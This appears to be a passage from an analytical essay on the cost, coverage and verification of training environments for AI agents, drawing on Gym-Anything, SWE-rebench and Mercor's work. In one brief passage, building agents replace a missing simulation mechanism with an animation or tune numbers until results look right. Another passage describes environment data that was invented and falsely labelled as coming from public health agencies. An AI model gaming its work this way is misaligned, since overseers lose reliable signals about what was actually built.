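The 200 flagged tasks took 404 hours, an average of about two hours each, or $300 at Foody's $150 an hour. Dividing those hours by all 480 repaired or discarded tasks gives about 50 minutes each, which is too low because a later review made the changes to 340 of them. The models' flags weren't reliable enough to act on without the engineers' work, and 43 of the flagged tasks were left unchanged. The engineers didn't write new tests, so 33 tasks with insufficient tests were discarded. The new version still had the faulty tests that Rajan's audit found.

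Checking may have to continue as models improve, because Dan and colleagues found that stronger agents ran into faults that earlier agents had never reached. Some of this work can be automated. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) extends the SWE-rebench V2 method with a loop in which one model attempts a task, another judges whether the task is at fault, and a third repairs it.

How much checking is worth buying depends on the cost of compute. Suppose making and checking a task costs c, training on it costs k, and a share s of the tasks is sound. The cost per sound task is then

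(c + k) / s.

The table applies this formula to the two compute figures. The shares of sound tasks are illustrative.

| Tasks | Cost to make and check | Sound | Total with $278 of compute | Total with $2,400 of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, no human check | $20 | 70% | $426 | $3,457 |
| Generated, then two hours of human checking | $320 | 95% | $629 | $2,863 |
| Hand-built | $1,000 | 95% | $1,345 | $3,579 |

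Generating tasks and accepting the waste makes sense when compute is cheap, but when it is expensive, paying someone to check the tasks costs less overall. Hand-building costs the most in both cases, even though the 95% figure is generous given OpenAI's estimate for SWE-Bench Pro. But the formula treats all sound tasks as equally useful, when a lawyer's task that teaches something no generator would have produced could easily be worth $1,000. It also assumes that a faulty task does no harm beyond wasting compute.

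### What a count leaves out

Low prices make it easy to produce many environments, and the total depends heavily on what a developer counts as one. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had coding agents build simulations of physical work. One is a welding cell, which runs with six robot setups and has 10,000 variations in details such as the position of the steel plate, so a single welding task can start in 60,000 ways. They sensibly don't count these separately, and report 25 simulations and 200 training and test environments.

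Near-duplicates are a problem in software too. OpenSWE has about ten times as many tasks as R2E-Gym's curated set, but it draws on about 12,800 projects instead of ten, so the two differ much more in variety than in number of tasks.

More tasks from the same generator may also measure much the same thing. Li and colleagues tested eight models on their 1,040 tasks and on a separate set of 104. For six of the models, the average scores on the two sets were within 2.5 points of each other. The smaller set could therefore serve as a cheaper benchmark. The similar scores also suggest that the larger set's 936 additional tasks add more precision than coverage, which is expected because both sets use the same 15 services.

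Environments built by the same model can all lack the same feature. Suppose 1,000 people each build an imitation shop, and each independently has a 20% chance of forgetting refunds. About 800 of the shops will have them. If one model builds all 1,000, there might instead be an 80% chance that every shop has refunds and a 20% chance that none does. The expected number is still 800, but the chance of having no shop with refunds rises from almost zero to 20%. Real models fall between these two cases because their output varies from one attempt to the next.

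Other kinds of tasks are missing because nobody asked for them. *Longtail-SWE* collects tasks in programming languages that other datasets mostly neglect, a gap that generating more Python tasks would not have filled.

### Choosing software by occupation

A better way to plan coverage is to start with the work people do. Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, began with about 900 US occupations and used employment and wages to estimate how much each contributes to GDP. A model with web search then listed the software each occupation uses. The value they assign to a program is the sum, over all occupations, of

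occupation's GDP × share of work done on computers × software category's share × program's share of that category.

Suppose an occupation contributes $100 billion, half its work is on computers, 40% of that computer work is in spreadsheets, and Excel has 75% of spreadsheet use. The occupation adds $100 billion × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = $15 billion to Excel's total.

This produced a list of about 16,600 programs. Aggarwal and colleagues chose 200 of them, taking the most valuable and adding others so that all 22 major occupation groups had some software. Agents installed the real programs and loaded them with data, while separate agents audited the results using screenshots and logs. For each program, a strong agent wrote about five tasks, and a cheaper model used these as examples to write 75 more. After filtering, 12,103 tasks remained.

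With the examples, 88.9% of the cheap tasks started in the right state, compared with 55.2% without them. In the three programs that Aggarwal and colleagues examined closely, the model without examples also tended to write tasks that demonstrated the software's features instead of tasks that a professional would do.

The training results are a good argument for covering many programs. When a 2-billion-parameter model was trained on a quarter or half of the programs, it improved on the others only 22–27% as much as it did when trained on all 200. On the programs it had trained on, it improved 65–87% as much. A larger model might transfer more, but this one clearly needed practice with the particular software. Its pass rate remained very low, rising from 1.6% to 4.4% with the full training set.

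The selection still misses a lot. Only about 3,400 of the 16,600 programs were free, had a graphical interface, and worked without an online account or special hardware. Aggarwal and colleagues replaced the others with the closest program they could run, which might teach an agent the general job but not the screens that most workers see. The software shares are also a model's estimates, so a mistake about what nurses use would affect which programs get built.

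*Gym-Anything* covers all 22 groups, but not all the work in each. A few programs can't represent everything that happens in healthcare, and much of any job happens outside a single program. Foody says that most people he asks estimate that 60 or 70% of their tasks involve other people, while only about 1% of evaluations test this. These figures are guesses, but *Gym-Anything* does little to close the gap, since its agents work alone with a keyboard and mouse.

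Aggarwal and Welleck applied a similar method to physical work. They selected 120 simulations and have built 25. This is harder for the agents because they must write the physics as well as set up the scene. Without audits, the agents sometimes replaced a missing mechanism with an animation, or adjusted numbers until the result looked right. A screenshot can't show whether a simulated bolt would hold, although it is good evidence that real accounting software is running.

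### Whether people still need to build environments

The best argument for automation is that building environments is mostly programming. Aggarwal and Welleck expect better coding models to produce better simulations without needing more experts, and the same should apply to office software. Models can also do part of the checking. In *Gym-Anything*, auditors that used a different model from the builder found an average of 2.1 more problems per environment than auditors that used the same model. In one medical environment, the model that built it accepted the patient data as realistic, but the other model read the script and found that the data was invented and labelled as coming from public health agencies.

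The distinction between hand-built and generated work is already unclear. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how a company can make sure its contractors aren't "just using LLMs". Foody thinks experts should use models to fill in the details of the scenarios they design.

But Foody argues that people have to write most tasks and verifiers, because a model can't reliably recognize its own mistakes. He says Anthropic's Fable, for example, might get half of the grading criteria wrong, which is too much noise for training to improve the model. A lawyer can judge a memo that is better than anything the model could write. In Mercor's training run, 1,800 tasks written with experts raised GLM-4.7's score on corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%, and Foody reports gains on other benchmarks.

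Foody has a stake in this conclusion. The training run also had no comparison with generated tasks, so it shows that expert-made tasks work, but not that experts are necessary. He accepts exceptions, including mathematics, some programming, some computer security, and any case where a weaker model learns from tasks written by a stronger one. DeepSeek's generator, which wrote tasks that it usually failed to solve itself, is another exception.

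*Gym-Anything* compared three kinds of verifier with human judgments of 60 rollouts. Checking programs written by a model agreed with the human judgments only 43% of the time, mainly because they misread the software's files. A model that simply judged the whole rollout agreed 82% of the time, and one given a checklist and the known answers from the environment's setup data agreed 93%.

A model can grade well when the environment already contains the answer, such as the location of a tumour in a labelled scan. But somebody had to label that scan, and a legal memo has no such answer to grade against. Foody's argument is strongest for work like the memo, which is judged mainly on quality, and weakest for work that a program can check.

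The largest AI companies publish little about how they build environments, so their spending is some of the best evidence of what they believe. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Foody says some frontier companies might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. If so, they don't yet think generated tasks can fully replace human-made ones, although they may be buying both kinds.

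Redwood Research's essay argues that much better environments probably wouldn't make AI progress suddenly faster. Companies have been improving their environments for some time, and those improvements are already part of the trend. Progress depends on many such advances, each of which feels enormous to the people working on it, so another one mostly keeps the trend going.

The essay discusses the objection that models will soon build their own environments and learn from them in a loop. It says this could speed up progress, but that the effect would grow gradually because models will help people build environments long before they can do it alone. Its guess was that models were perhaps three years from building good environments mostly unaided. A year later, agents were writing whole applications and physics simulations with little human help, so construction came sooner than the essay predicted.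 It is less clear whether the results are good, because people have found many bugs and faulty verifiers in them.

The essay also calculates that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. The same sum would buy about six million at OpenSWE's $163. Training on all six million would cost $1.7 billion at $278 each, or almost $15 billion at $2,400. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected research computing budget for 2026 at about $19 billion. At that scale, compute would run short before environments did. Real repair tasks would run out even earlier, since Badertdinov and colleagues found fewer than a million pull requests that could supply one.
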